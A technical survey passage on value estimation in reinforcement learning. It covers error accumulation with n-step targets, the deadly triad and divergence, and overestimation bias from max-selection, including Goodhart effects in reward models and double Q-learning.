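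V(s) = αρˢ, where ρ = (1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)) / (2pγ).

With p = 0.4, ρ is about 0.73 for γ = 0.9 and about 0.96 for γ = 0.99. Ten steps from the boundary, about 5% of the original error remains when γ = 0.9 and about 64% when γ = 0.99. As γ approaches 1, the error approaches α everywhere. Monte Carlo targets would set every estimate except the one at state 0 to its true value of zero.

In this solution, the estimate at every state except state 0 is wrong even though its expected TD error is exactly zero. The TD error at state 0 is also small, about 0.05 with α = 1 and γ = 0.99, because the neighbouring estimate has risen almost as far as the faulty one.

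### Longer targets and what they cost

N-step targets limit the accumulation of error directly, by reducing the number of bootstraps along a chain of H steps to H/n. But they include the results of later logged actions, which may be worse than the actions the policy being evaluated would take.

Xu and colleagues combine the two effects in an approximate law:

squared error at the start ≈ (H/n)L + (1 − 1/n)²H²Ā².

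L is the mean squared gap between the estimates and their n-step targets. Ā is the average advantage of the logged actions in those targets. An action's advantage is its value minus the state's value under the policy the learner is evaluating, so it is negative when the action is worse than what the policy would do.

The law follows from dividing the chain into H/n blocks of n steps. Each block contributes one random training error, and the variances of these errors add up to (H/n)L. The first logged action in each block doesn't bias the target, because the learner is estimating the value of that action. The other n − 1 actions add their advantages to the target, for a total of (1 − 1/n)HĀ over all the blocks. Squaring this total gives the second term.

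The derivation assumes a deterministic chain with a known final value and no discounting. It also assumes that the training errors average zero and are nearly independent between blocks, while the losses from poor actions all have the same sign and never cancel. It ignores interactions between the two kinds of error. L may also change with n in practice, though the table below keeps it at 0.01. With H = 1000, the law gives these typical errors at the start:

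| Steps in the target | Logged actions lose 0.001 each | Logged actions lose 0.01 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 9.9 |

Longer targets keep helping when the logs are nearly perfect, but when the logs are only slightly worse, a single step is best and ten-step targets nearly triple the error. One-step and ten-step targets break even at a loss of about 0.0033 per action. This point also shifts with the length of the task, because the error from poor actions grows with H² and the random part only with H. At H = 10,000 and a loss of 0.001 per action, ten-step targets lose almost all their advantage, with an error of about 9.5 compared with 10 for one-step targets.

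### A billion transitions without rewards

The lock is artificial. Park and colleagues tested whether more data and bigger networks would solve the problem in realistic tasks. They used up to a billion recorded transitions for each of four simulated tasks, about a thousand times the usual amount. In one task a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze, in another a robot arm rearranges eight cubes, and in the other two the arm solves button puzzles. Scripts produced the data by wandering through the maze, moving random cubes or pressing random buttons. The data contained no rewards, and the learners had to work out from it how to reach any goal in as few steps as possible.

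Park and colleagues tested the methods under favourable conditions, with exact readings of the robot's state instead of camera images and without test goals that might require behaviour outside the data. They also checked that the same algorithms succeeded on versions with fewer objects. Even so, none of four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely with the eight cubes. Success rates often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew. Enlarging one TD method's networks by up to 35 times, to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but not with the cubes.

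Replacing that method's one-step targets with n-step targets, while keeping the networks and everything else the same, made a large difference on many of the tasks. This is good evidence that the number of bootstraps matters outside the lock.

Value errors do not explain all the failures, however. One of the four standard methods imitated the recorded behaviour without using a value function, and it also failed. A long task also makes the policy harder to learn, because the right action can depend on the whole route to a distant goal. Park and colleagues reduced this difficulty by splitting the policy in two. A high-level policy picks a subgoal a few steps ahead, and a low-level policy chooses the actions to reach it. Splitting the pure imitation policy in this way improved results on different tasks from those where n-step targets had helped.

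Their own method, SHARSA, shortens both the chain of estimates and the policy's task:

1. A generative model trained on the logs proposes several states that the robot could reach in n steps.
2. A value function scores each proposal as a subgoal on the way to the final goal, and the method keeps the highest.
3. A second model, which imitates the logs, chooses the actions that lead to the subgoal.

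SHARSA trains its value function by Sarsa with n-step targets, so the function estimates the results of the recorded behaviour. SHARSA and a variant that also applies a value function to the low-level actions were the only methods with meaningful success on all four tasks. Neither mastered all of them, and in some cases performance fell as the data grew. SHARSA also assumes that the recorded behaviour is close to optimal over short stretches, and the second term of the n-step law stays small only when this holds.

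### Following only the good actions

If the best length for a target depends on the quality of the logged actions, a learner could choose the length separately at each point in the log. Xu and colleagues built such a method and called it Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning, or HQL. For each logged action, an imitation model proposes N other actions for the same state. If the value function rates the logged action at least as highly as the best proposal, the target continues through it. Otherwise the target stops there and uses an estimate. In symbols, the target is

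Yₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) + γcₜ₊₁[Yₜ₊₁ − Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)],

where c is 1 if the logged action passes the test and 0 if it does not. Suppose there is no discounting and no immediate reward, the next state and the logged action there both have an estimate of 10, and the rest of the log supports a target of 12 for that action. If the action passes, the target for the present step is 12. If it fails, the target is 10.

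Older corrections for logged actions compare the probabilities that the two policies assign to an action, but many modern generative policies do not supply these probabilities. Xu and colleagues showed that the comparison can be calculated from the estimated values alone when the policy favours high-value actions among those in the data. Their pass-or-fail test is the limit of this calculation for a policy that always takes the best of those actions.

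One test of HQL used a version of the combination lock with faulty logs. Each recorded segment had 64 steps, and each action after the first had a small probability of being replaced with the wrong one. At the highest setting, 2.2% per action, only a quarter of the segments were free of mistakes. The 64-step targets worked well on clean data but failed as soon as there were any mistakes. One-step targets were insensitive to the mistakes, but their error grew about a thousandfold between locks of 512 and 4,096 states. HQL had a lower error than either at every lock length.

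A thousandfold increase is much more than the law predicts for a lock eight times as long. If the TD errors had stayed the same size, the accumulated error would have grown by a factor of 2.8 for random errors and 8 for a constant bias. The TD errors must therefore have grown too. The law describes only how errors of a given size add up, and a longer task can also make each error harder to remove.

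On six groups of simulated robot tasks, HQL succeeded in 40% of attempts after training on logs alone and in 74% after a further million steps of practice. The best fixed length, eight steps, reached 49% after practice. A version that used the same segments without the test did worst. Xu and colleagues also tested the methods on eight longer manipulation tasks, in which each decision covered 25 movements. HQL succeeded in 82% of attempts, against 53% for 100-step targets and 46% for 200-step targets. However, they trained each method only once per task.

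HQL's targets were short. In the robot tasks, 77% covered a single step, 17% covered two, and none covered more than six of the 16 available. The average was about 1.3 steps, which by the n-step law would reduce the accumulated random error by only about an eighth. Fewer bootstraps alone can hardly account for the gains, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the choice of which targets to extend.

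The test's stated limitation is that it relies on the value function's own ranking of actions. If the value function overrates a bad logged action, the target continues through that action and includes its poor results. If it overrates one of the proposals, a good logged action fails the test. Comparing more proposals also makes the test harder to pass. A logged action that is no different from the N proposals has only a 1 in N + 1 chance of ranking first. Average success fell from 60% with 4 proposals to 52% with 8 and 46% with 16, although the number of proposals also set how many actions the agent compared when acting.

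### Is the horizon problem fixable?

Two other methods from 2026 also use long stretches of experience while reducing the error that poor logged actions introduce. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) keeps the one-step target and adds limits based on the log. If an agent collected certain rewards over several steps and then reached a state of known value, the best policy must be able to do at least as well from the same starting point. Suppose the estimate for an action is 10. If the recorded continuation adds up to 13, the method pushes the estimate up. If it adds up to 7, this limit has no effect, because later actions may have caused the poor result. A matching upper limit pushes a later estimate down if that estimate implies a better result than the best earlier choice could give.

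The largest gain was in the giant humanoid maze. Training with one-step targets never solved it, and in 14 of 15 runs the average learned value rose above zero, although no reward in the task is positive. Four steps was the best fixed length, with 38.4% success, while 64 steps gave only 6.1%. Using limits drawn from 64-step stretches raised success to 75.7%. Xu and colleagues compared methods using the same number of targets per update. In their comparison, the method of Abraham and colleagues averaged 62% over the six groups of tasks after practice, 12 points below HQL. HQL reached only 28% in the giant maze under those conditions, so the ranking probably depends on the task and the computing budget.

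The limits are strictly valid only on average, but the method applies them to single runs, so a lucky run in a random environment can push an estimate too high. To test this, Abraham and colleagues added random noise to the actions. Their method still did at least as well as one-step learning at every noise level they tried.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, Chung, Lee and Oh (2026) replace the logged future with a predicted one. Their model generates a state that the current policy might reach n steps ahead, for any chosen n, in a single prediction. A target can then use a state far ahead on the policy's own path, which removes the bias from poor logged actions if the predictions are accurate. The next table compares the method's success rates, in per cent, with those of TD(λ) on the logged trajectories.

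| Tasks | Logged trajectories | Predicted futures |
|---|---|---|
| 50 standard tasks | 52 | 55 |
| 25 tasks with noisy data | 23 | 39 |
| 25 long tasks | 13 | 22 |
| 5 of the long tasks, in the giant humanoid maze | 46 | 10 |

Predicted futures helped most where the logs were poor, as expected from the n-step law. In the giant maze they did far worse than the logs, and Chung and colleagues suggest that an accurate model is hard to learn for such a large and complex environment. The model also learns by bootstrapping, using its own prediction for n steps to learn its prediction for n + 1 steps, so some of the error moves from the value function into the model.

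In *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, an essay about the billion-transition experiments, Seohong Park makes the more general objection that most existing remedies reduce the problem only by a constant factor. Under the n-step law, for example, ten-step targets on perfect logs give the same error on a 10,000-step task as one-step targets give on a 1,000-step task. Park doubts that current Q-learning can handle tasks of more than about 100 meaningful decisions. He proposes hierarchies with any number of levels, learning inside a model of the environment, and methods that avoid TD learning.

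HQL's results on the lock are the best evidence against a fixed limit, because its target lengths adapt to the data and its error stayed low up to 4,096 states. But the lock has only two actions per state, and its data cover both. In the robot tasks, coverage is incomplete and there are no exact values to compare with. The higher success rates there show better decisions, but the remaining value error is unknown.

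## When do bootstrapped values grow without limit?

The errors in the previous section built up along a chain of estimates, but they stayed finite. TD learning can also diverge, which means that the estimates keep growing for as long as training continues. This can happen when three ingredients come together:

- Function approximation: the estimates for different states share parameters, as in a neural network, so they change together.
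- Bootstrapping: the training target contains one of those estimates.
- Off-policy data: the learner updates states in different proportions from those in which the policy it is evaluating would visit them.

Sutton and Barto named this combination the deadly triad in their 2018 textbook. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an early example that Leemon Baird published in 1995. In it, five outer states all lead to one inner state. When the states are sampled uniformly during training, the weights of a linear value function grow without bound.

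### Two states and one weight

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains the problem with a smaller example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997). One state always leads to a second, and every reward is zero, so the true values are also zero. The value function has a single weight w and estimates the value of the first state as w and the second as 2w.

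Suppose the learner updates only the first state. The target is 2γw, so the update is

w ← w + α(2γw − w) = [1 + α(2γ − 1)]w.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, each update multiplies w by 1.098, so after 100 updates the estimate is about 11,500 times its starting value. Each update moves w towards a target of 1.98w, but it also moves the target further in the same direction, so the gap between them widens. For any γ above 0.5, the magnitude of w grows without limit unless w starts at zero.

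The growth stops if any of the ingredients is missing. In a table with one entry per state, the first estimate would settle at 0.99 times the second, which would never change. With Monte Carlo targets, every target would be zero and w would shrink towards zero. On-policy data would also include updates from the second state. Suppose the process stays there with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise ends. The expected target for the second state is then 0.9 × 0.99 × 2w, or about 1.78w, which is below the estimate of 2w. An update there multiplies w by about 0.956.

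On average, the policy visits the second state ten times for each visit to the first. Multiplying w once by 1.098 and ten times by 0.956 reduces it by about 30%. If the learner instead updates both states equally often, each pair of updates increases w by 5%, and the estimates diverge. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) uses a version in which the second state never ends and gets 1% of the updates. The second state's target is then 1.98w and its estimate is 2w, so its updates barely reduce w, and w grows almost as fast as it would without them.

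Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that on-policy TD learning converges for any linear value function with independent features. If the learner samples states as often as the policy visits them in the long run, the next states have the same distribution as the present ones, so the mean squared error of the estimates is no larger at the next states, and discounting makes it smaller. Fitting a linear function to the resulting targets doesn't increase the error if the fit weights states by that same distribution. But if the learner samples states in other proportions, the error can be larger at the next states. For example, it might sample only one state, which always leads to another where the error is twice as large.

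The survey's further claim that any two of the three ingredients are safe together is true for linear value functions, but not for neural networks in general. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also found divergence with nonlinear functions, and *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy and White, 2026) limits the convergence guarantee for ordinary TD updates to linear functions and on-policy data.

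### How far the data can depart from the policy

Off-policy data do not always cause divergence. *TD Convergence* (Asadi, Sabach and colleagues, 2023) treats TD learning as a series of fitting problems. In each one, the parameters in the target stay fixed at θ while the learner adjusts a second copy, w, to fit the target. Then w replaces θ. If the learner updates only the first state, w moves towards 2γθ, and a complete fit multiplies the weight by 2γ. The paper calls the influence of θ the target force and the influence of w the optimisation force. For the first state, these are 2γ and 1, so the target force is larger whenever γ exceeds one half. For the second state, the optimisation force is always larger.

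When the data includes both states, convergence depends on how the updates are divided between them. In the example with γ = 0.99 and a 10% chance of ending, their formula gives convergence if the first state receives less than about 31% of the updates. Following the policy would give it about 9%. Many off-policy mixtures therefore also converge, and one that gave the first state a smaller share than the policy does would converge faster than on-policy data.

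Asadi and colleagues proved that TD learning converges whenever the optimisation force exceeds the target force. The proof covers a range of loss functions and targets that stay fixed for any number of steps. It requires each fitting problem to have a single, well-defined minimum. Ordinary neural networks do not guarantee this, and the researchers left that case open.

### How often deep networks diverge

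Van Hasselt and colleagues measured how often value estimates diverge in variants of the deep Q-network. They trained each of 336 configurations three times on each of 57 Atari games. Rewards were between −1 and 1 and the discount factor γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude. They counted a run as "soft divergence" if any estimate passed that limit.

Value estimates did not grow without bound in any run, but they passed 100 in 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning. They often rose above a million and then came back down. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern in the two-state example by adding a second adjustable parameter, which made the estimates w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). These estimates grew at first and then converged to zero. Extra parameters can therefore let a network's estimates recover from an early explosion, although larger networks in the Atari experiments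 passed 100 more often than small ones (67% of runs against 53%).

Changing the other two ingredients, bootstrapping and off-policy data, had the expected effect. Estimates passed the limit in 94% of the Q-learning runs with one-step targets and 21% of those with ten-step targets, which bootstrap less. Sampling transitions with large TD errors more often, which makes the data more off-policy, raised the rate from 52% to 77%. Agents with impossible value estimates usually played worse, but some with estimates around 1,000 played reasonably well, probably because they still ranked the actions roughly correctly.

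### Self-excitation in fixed datasets

These Atari agents kept collecting new experience that could correct their estimates, but a learner with a fixed dataset can't collect any. In *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) traced divergence in that setting to a feedback loop they call self-excitation.

Let x be a recorded state and action, and let x* be the next state with the action the learner would choose there. An update to Q(x) also changes Q(x*), by an amount that depends on G(x*, x), the inner product of the two estimates' gradients with respect to the network's parameters. If γG(x*, x) is larger than G(x, x), the update moves the target further than the estimate, and the TD error grows. In the two-state example, with x as the first state, G(x*, x) = 2 and G(x, x) = 1, which gives the condition 2γ > 1 again.

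For a whole dataset, the values of G form matrices, and with learning rate η the TD errors u change as

u ← (I + ηA)u, where A = γG(X*, X) − G(X, X).

The errors grow without limit if A has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. Yue and colleagues computed this eigenvalue during training and found that it became positive in the runs that diverged. In one run, they used data from steps 450 to 500 to predict that the estimates would become infinite at step 605, and training broke down at that step.

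The theory assumes that the learner's chosen actions and the pattern of G stabilise during training. Yue and colleagues saw this in their experiments but could not fully explain it. The chosen actions moved to the edge of the allowed range, where data is often absent. The analysis also leaves out target networks and does not apply to learners that collect new data.

### Target networks and normalisation

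In the two-state example, a target network only slows the growth. If the learner copies w to it every 100 updates, then between copies w converges to 1.98 times the last copied weight, so w takes about 1,400 updates to grow as much as it would in 100 without a target network.

*Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) proved convergence for linear value functions by combining a modified target network with ridge regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The penalty changes the solution, however. To stop the growth in the two-state example, it would have to shrink the fitted weight by a factor of at least 1.98, which would also roughly halve the value fitted to any correct, nonzero target.

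Yue and colleagues instead changed how the network generalises. In an ordinary network, changing the estimate at one input could change the estimate at a distant input about 4.5 times as much. They added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within each layer to a standard mean and spread. Updates then had their strongest effect at the updated input, and the effect faded with distance. Weight decay and dropout, two other common regularisation methods, did not prevent divergence in the same test.

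Layer normalisation helped most when data was scarce. Yue and colleagues kept only 1% of the transitions in nine robot datasets, where an expert would score about 900 points in total. Layer normalisation raised one standard method's score from 50 to 300 and another's from 70 to 228. It made little difference with the full datasets. In two tasks where the agent collected its own data, layer normalisation could also replace the target network. Without either, the agent's score stayed near zero.

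### Classification in place of regression

Most value networks output one number and train on its squared distance from the TD target. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) divided the range of possible values into bins and trained the network to assign each bin a probability, using cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. The estimate is the average of the bin values, weighted by these probabilities. They also converted each target into probabilities, so a target of 43 could become 0.7 on the bin at 40 and 0.3 on the bin at 50. The version that worked best spread each target over about six neighbouring bins.

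In offline training on 17 Atari games, networks trained with the squared loss got worse as training continued, while the best classification versions generally stayed stable. When Farebrother and colleagues trained one policy on 63 variants of Asteroids, larger networks did much worse than smaller ones with the squared loss but slightly better with classification.

An estimate built from bins stays within their range, so it cannot grow without limit, but it could still settle far too high. Bounding the outputs does not explain the gains, because it brought no improvement when combined with the squared loss. Farebrother and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to less overfitting to noisy targets. When they removed the randomness from the Atari games, the two losses performed about equally well. These experiments measured performance, and there is no proof that the method converges to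 accurate values.

### Gradient TD

The ordinary TD update treats the target as a constant, although the target depends on the same parameters as the estimate. Gradient TD methods add a correction for this. They train a second function h(s) to predict the average TD error δ in each state. One version then changes the parameters in proportion to

δ∇V(s) − γh(s)∇V(s′),

where ∇V is the gradient of the estimate with respect to the parameters. In the two-state example with updates only at the first state, δ = (2γ − 1)w. If h has learned this value exactly, the total change is

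(2γ − 1)w − 2γ(2γ − 1)w = −(2γ − 1)²w.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, each update now multiplies w by about 0.904, so w converges to zero on the data that made ordinary TD diverge.

*The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) names gradient TD and emphatic TD as the two most important solutions to the deadly triad when the policy is fixed. Emphatic TD gives more weight to states that the policy under evaluation would visit often. Both methods have convergence proofs for linear value functions. In *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, White and White (2021) extended gradient TD to neural networks and observed that practitioners had mostly avoided such methods, considering them complex and poor in performance.

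Gradient TD has done better in more recent work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (Elelimy, Daley and colleagues, 2025) put it into PPO, a widely used actor-critic method, and the new version did significantly better than the original in two simulated robot tasks and about the same in two others. Elelimy and White later reported that, without storing past experience, they got results comparable to or better than PPO's in most environments. But their tests included both gradient and ordinary TD updates, so the results do not show that the gradient correction was responsible.

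The variant that performs best in practice pulls h towards zero, which weakens the correction and makes the update more like ordinary TD. At a common setting, h in the two-state example settles at half the TD error, and w grows by about 10% in 100 updates. This is far slower than the original 11,500-fold growth, but w still diverges.

Most of these guarantees also assume discounted returns. *On the Divergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning without Local Clocks* (2026) studies divergence in a form of TD learning based on average reward per step. According to the paper, attempts to break the triad in this setting must also account for how fast the learner updates its estimate of the average reward.

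### Stable but wrong

Estimates can converge to values far from the true ones. Patterson and colleagues cite a 2011 result by Kolter in which the solution shared by TD and gradient TD has an arbitrarily large value error. The two-state example shows how this can happen if the move out of the first state earns a reward of 1, which makes the true values 1 and 0. The chance of ending from the second state is still 10%, and γ is 0.99.

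| Share of updates at the first state | Estimate for the first state | Estimate for the second state |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (on-policy) | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 30% | 27 | 54 |
| More than 31% | diverges | diverges |

A single weight cannot represent both true values, so even the on-policy solution is wrong. With 30% of the updates at the first state, TD learning still converges, but its estimates are far worse than the on-policy ones. Gradient TD would converge to the same poor estimates. The error grows without limit as the first state's share of updates approaches the point where TD learning diverges.

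A deep network's value estimates can also be inaccurate without diverging. In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated dog to walk, using a critic that already had bounded features, a classification loss and a correction for overestimation. They held back some recorded transitions from training, then reset the simulator to those states and tried the actions that the current policy would take. The critic's error was larger on these actions than on the held-back recorded ones. Its estimates did not diverge, but they were too high, and more so when the critic was updated more times per new observation.

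To fix this, they supplied data for the policy's own actions. A learned model of the environment predicts the reward and next state for these actions, and the predictions replace 5% of the samples in each training batch. This removed the early overestimation. On the dog tasks, performance stayed level or improved as they increased the number of updates per observation, whereas without the generated data it stagnated or fell.

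The choice of actions mattered more than the additional data. When the model generated results for random actions, performance fell almost to its level without generated data. Model quality also mattered, since smaller models gave smaller gains. Voelcker and colleagues expect a model's errors to do less harm than a critic's because the policy searches for actions that the critic overrates, while the model's prediction errors do not depend on that search.

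## Why does choosing the highest estimate select for errors?

A policy that searches for high estimates tends to select overestimated actions, even when the critic's errors average zero. Suppose an agent compares several actions that are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because the true values are equal, the action with the highest estimate is the one with the largest error. If the agent picks that action, its estimate will be too high on average.

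With two actions, the higher estimate equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The average has an expected value of 0 and the gap has an expected value of 1.13, so the higher estimate exceeds the truth by an expected 0.56. This rises to 1.54 for ten actions and 2.51 for a hundred. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, so the bias comes entirely from selecting the highest.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions in general. If a company ranks projects by estimated profit and funds the top one, it should expect to be disappointed, even if its analysts do not tend to be optimistic. In one example, the estimates of three alternatives have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the true values are a fixed distance apart. The table uses figures from the 2007 correction because the original paper understated the disappointment.

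| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The overestimate is largest when all the alternatives are equally good, but in that case it doesn't matter which one is chosen. The size of the overestimate is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does.

### What bootstrapping adds

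Q-learning picks the highest estimate every time it computes a target, so the selection bias enters the values it learns. Suppose every state has ten equally good actions and fresh errors of the same kind enter at every update. If the estimates are already too high by B on average, the highest estimate in the next state is too high by B + 1.54. The target multiplies this by γ, so the bias settles where

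B = γ(B + 1.54), or B = 1.54γ/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.9 the bias is about 14, and for γ = 0.99 it is about 152, roughly a hundred times the bias of a single choice. Real learners usually have a smaller bias. A table with a shrinking step size averages out random errors over many updates, and the bias is smaller wherever one action is clearly the best. But neural networks keep some of their errors, for the reasons given earlier.

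Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to analyse this problem in Q-learning. They assumed errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. The highest of n equally good estimates is then too high by an average of

c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

They considered a task in which the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. The action that reaches the goal is worth 1, and the one before it should be worth γ, but the bias raises its estimate to γ(1 + c). If that exceeds 1, the estimates fall as the agent approaches the goal, and an agent that follows the highest estimate no longer gets there. With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, this happens when γ is above about 0.94.

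A lower γ causes a different problem on long paths, because distant states then have almost the same value and a small bias can reverse their order. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that for a 60-step path with five actions, Q-learning should fail at every γ unless the errors stay below about 0.0094, which is less than 1% of the reward.

Thrun and Schwartz tested the theory on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Even with the function approximator that worked best, the robot failed to learn at all when γ was 0.98. With one type of neural network, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1. They expected the bias to be large in navigation, where many movements are about equally good, and smaller in games, which often offer only a few good moves.

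Choosing the highest estimate can lead to overestimation even when the errors aren't random or independent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved that if m actions are equally good and the errors in their estimates sum to zero, with mean squared error C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions and C = 1, this is 0.33. They also fitted a curve for each of ten equally good actions to exact values at a handful of states, and the highest estimate was still above the true value at almost every state. More flexible curves passed through all the given points but were less accurate between them, which made the overestimation worse.

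### When overestimation does harm

If every estimate is too high by 152, the agent still makes the same choices. A bias does harm when it differs between actions. Suppose one move leads to a state with a single action worth 0.5, and another leads to a state with ten actions worth 0. The errors again have a standard deviation of 1, and there is no discounting. The average target is 0.5 for the first move and 1.54 for the second. Q-learning therefore tends to rate the worse move higher, because that move's target uses the highest of ten noisy estimates instead of just one.

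Overestimation also differs from deliberate optimism, in which an agent adds a bonus to actions it knows little about so that it will explore them. Van Hasselt and colleagues pointed out that overestimation arises only after updates, when the values appear certain. It may draw the agent to places where there is nothing useful to learn.

In six Atari games, the deep Q-network's estimates were consistently higher than the returns it actually obtained, although the games were deterministic and the network was flexible. In the games with the most extreme overestimates, scores fell when the overestimation began. This drop is stronger evidence of harm than high estimates alone, since some of the Atari agents in the previous section played reasonably well despite impossible value estimates.

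In most decisions the options also differ in true value, so a high score partly reflects a high true value. Suppose each option's score is the sum of its true value and an error. The two are independent, and both come from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Number of options | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner | Average true value of the best option |
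|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Comparing more options keeps improving the true result, but the winner is worth only half its score. Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction for this, which combines each estimate with prior knowledge about how values usually vary. For normal distributions centred on zero, the correction multiplies the score by

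variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the error).

Here the factor is one half for every option, so the correction removes the disappointment without changing the choice. When some estimates are less reliable than others, the correction can also change the choice. Suppose one option has an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 9, and another has an estimate of 1 with an error variance of 0.25. The corrected values are 0.3 and 0.8, so the second option is better. These variances are unknown when a neural network produces the estimates, so the critic ensembles described below use disagreement between networks as a rough substitute.

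### When harder selection stops helping

The steady gains in the table depend on how quickly large errors become rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied an optimiser that accepts only options scoring above a rising threshold. They assumed that error and true value are independent and that true values have no upper limit. If the tail of the error falls fast enough, as it does for a normal distribution, the average true value of the accepted options rises without limit. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true values, the average true value returns to what it would be without selection.

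The table gives the average true value of the accepted options under two kinds of error. The true values are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first kind is a normal error of the same size, and the second is a heavy-tailed error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1.

| Score threshold | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
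| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, moderate selection helps, but stronger selection loses the gain. A score above 10 almost always comes from a huge error, because a huge error is far more likely than a huge true value. Such scores are also easy to find, since about one option in a thousand exceeds 10, compared with about one in a trillion when errors are normally distributed.

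Kwa and colleagues named their result after Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". Many training methods penalise a policy for its KL divergence from a reference policy, which measures how far its probabilities have moved. Kwa and colleagues also showed that this safeguard can fail. In the heavy-tailed example, the reference policy produces outputs with an error above 1,000 once in a billion times. If training raises this to once in a thousand, the average score rises by about 1.5, but the divergence is only about 0.013. If training instead raises the frequency of errors above a million to one in a million, the score gain is the same and the divergence is only about 0.00003. A policy can therefore get a very high average score while staying close to the reference policy and doing no better than it.

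A bounded evaluator cannot have arbitrarily large errors, so this particular failure cannot occur with one. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models for language models, using random text, text generated by a language model and a search for high-scoring inputs. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, though the researchers could not search all possible inputs.

But light tails are not enough if the size of the error depends on the option. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, options with true values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with mean zero and variance 4, and all other options have no error. As the threshold rises, almost all the accepted options are ones worth at most 1 with large errors, so the average true value of the accepted options levels off at 1 instead of growing without limit. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but with these numbers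 it is 1, because options worth nearly 1 need the smallest error to pass a high threshold.

Errors concentrated on unusual inputs have a similar effect. Suppose true values are again normal with a standard deviation of 1. Of a thousand candidates, 990 are ordinary and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, while ten are unusual and have errors with a standard deviation of 3. On average, the highest-scoring ordinary candidate has a score of 3.3 and a true value of 3.2, while the highest-scoring unusual candidate has a score of 4.9 and a true value of only 0.5. An unusual candidate will usually have the highest score overall, even though the evaluator is accurate on 99% of the candidates. For a value function, the unusual inputs are often actions that the training data does not cover.

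### Selecting with one function and evaluating with another

The basic remedy is to use separate estimates for choosing an action and for judging it. In double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in *Double Q-learning* (2010), the learner trains two value functions on different experiences. To update Q₁, it chooses the next action a* with Q₁ but takes its value from Q₂:

target = r + γQ₂(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q₁(s′, a).

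Updates to Q₂ swap the roles of the two functions. If their errors are independent, the error that gave a* the highest value in Q₁ is unrelated to Q₂'s error on a*. In the example of ten equally good actions, the bias falls from 1.54 to zero.

When the actions differ in value, the double estimate can be too low. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and all errors have a standard deviation of 1. Q₁ picks the better action 76% of the time, so Q₂'s estimate of the chosen action averages 0.76. This is the correct average value of the action Q₁ picks, but it is lower than the better action's value of 1. The single estimate would average 1.20, which is too high.

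Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted double Q-learning to the deep Q-network with almost no extra computation. Their Double DQN chooses the action with the current network and evaluates it with the target network. In six Atari games, its estimates were much closer to the actual returns, and learning was more stable. But the target network is an older copy of the current network, so their errors are similar. If the two networks' errors are normal with correlation ρ, a fraction ρ of the selection bias remains. With ten equally good actions and ρ = 0.9, the remaining bias is 1.39 standard deviations of the error.

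*Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) trains two value estimates, each used to evaluate the actions chosen with the other. The estimates share most of a network but have their own output layers and train on different batches of experience. The method outperformed Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games and reduced overestimation more. It updates its network half as often as Double DQN but trains both estimates each time, and it ran about 11% slower. The estimates' errors are probably still correlated, because they share layers and draw their batches from the same store of experience.

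### The lower of two critics

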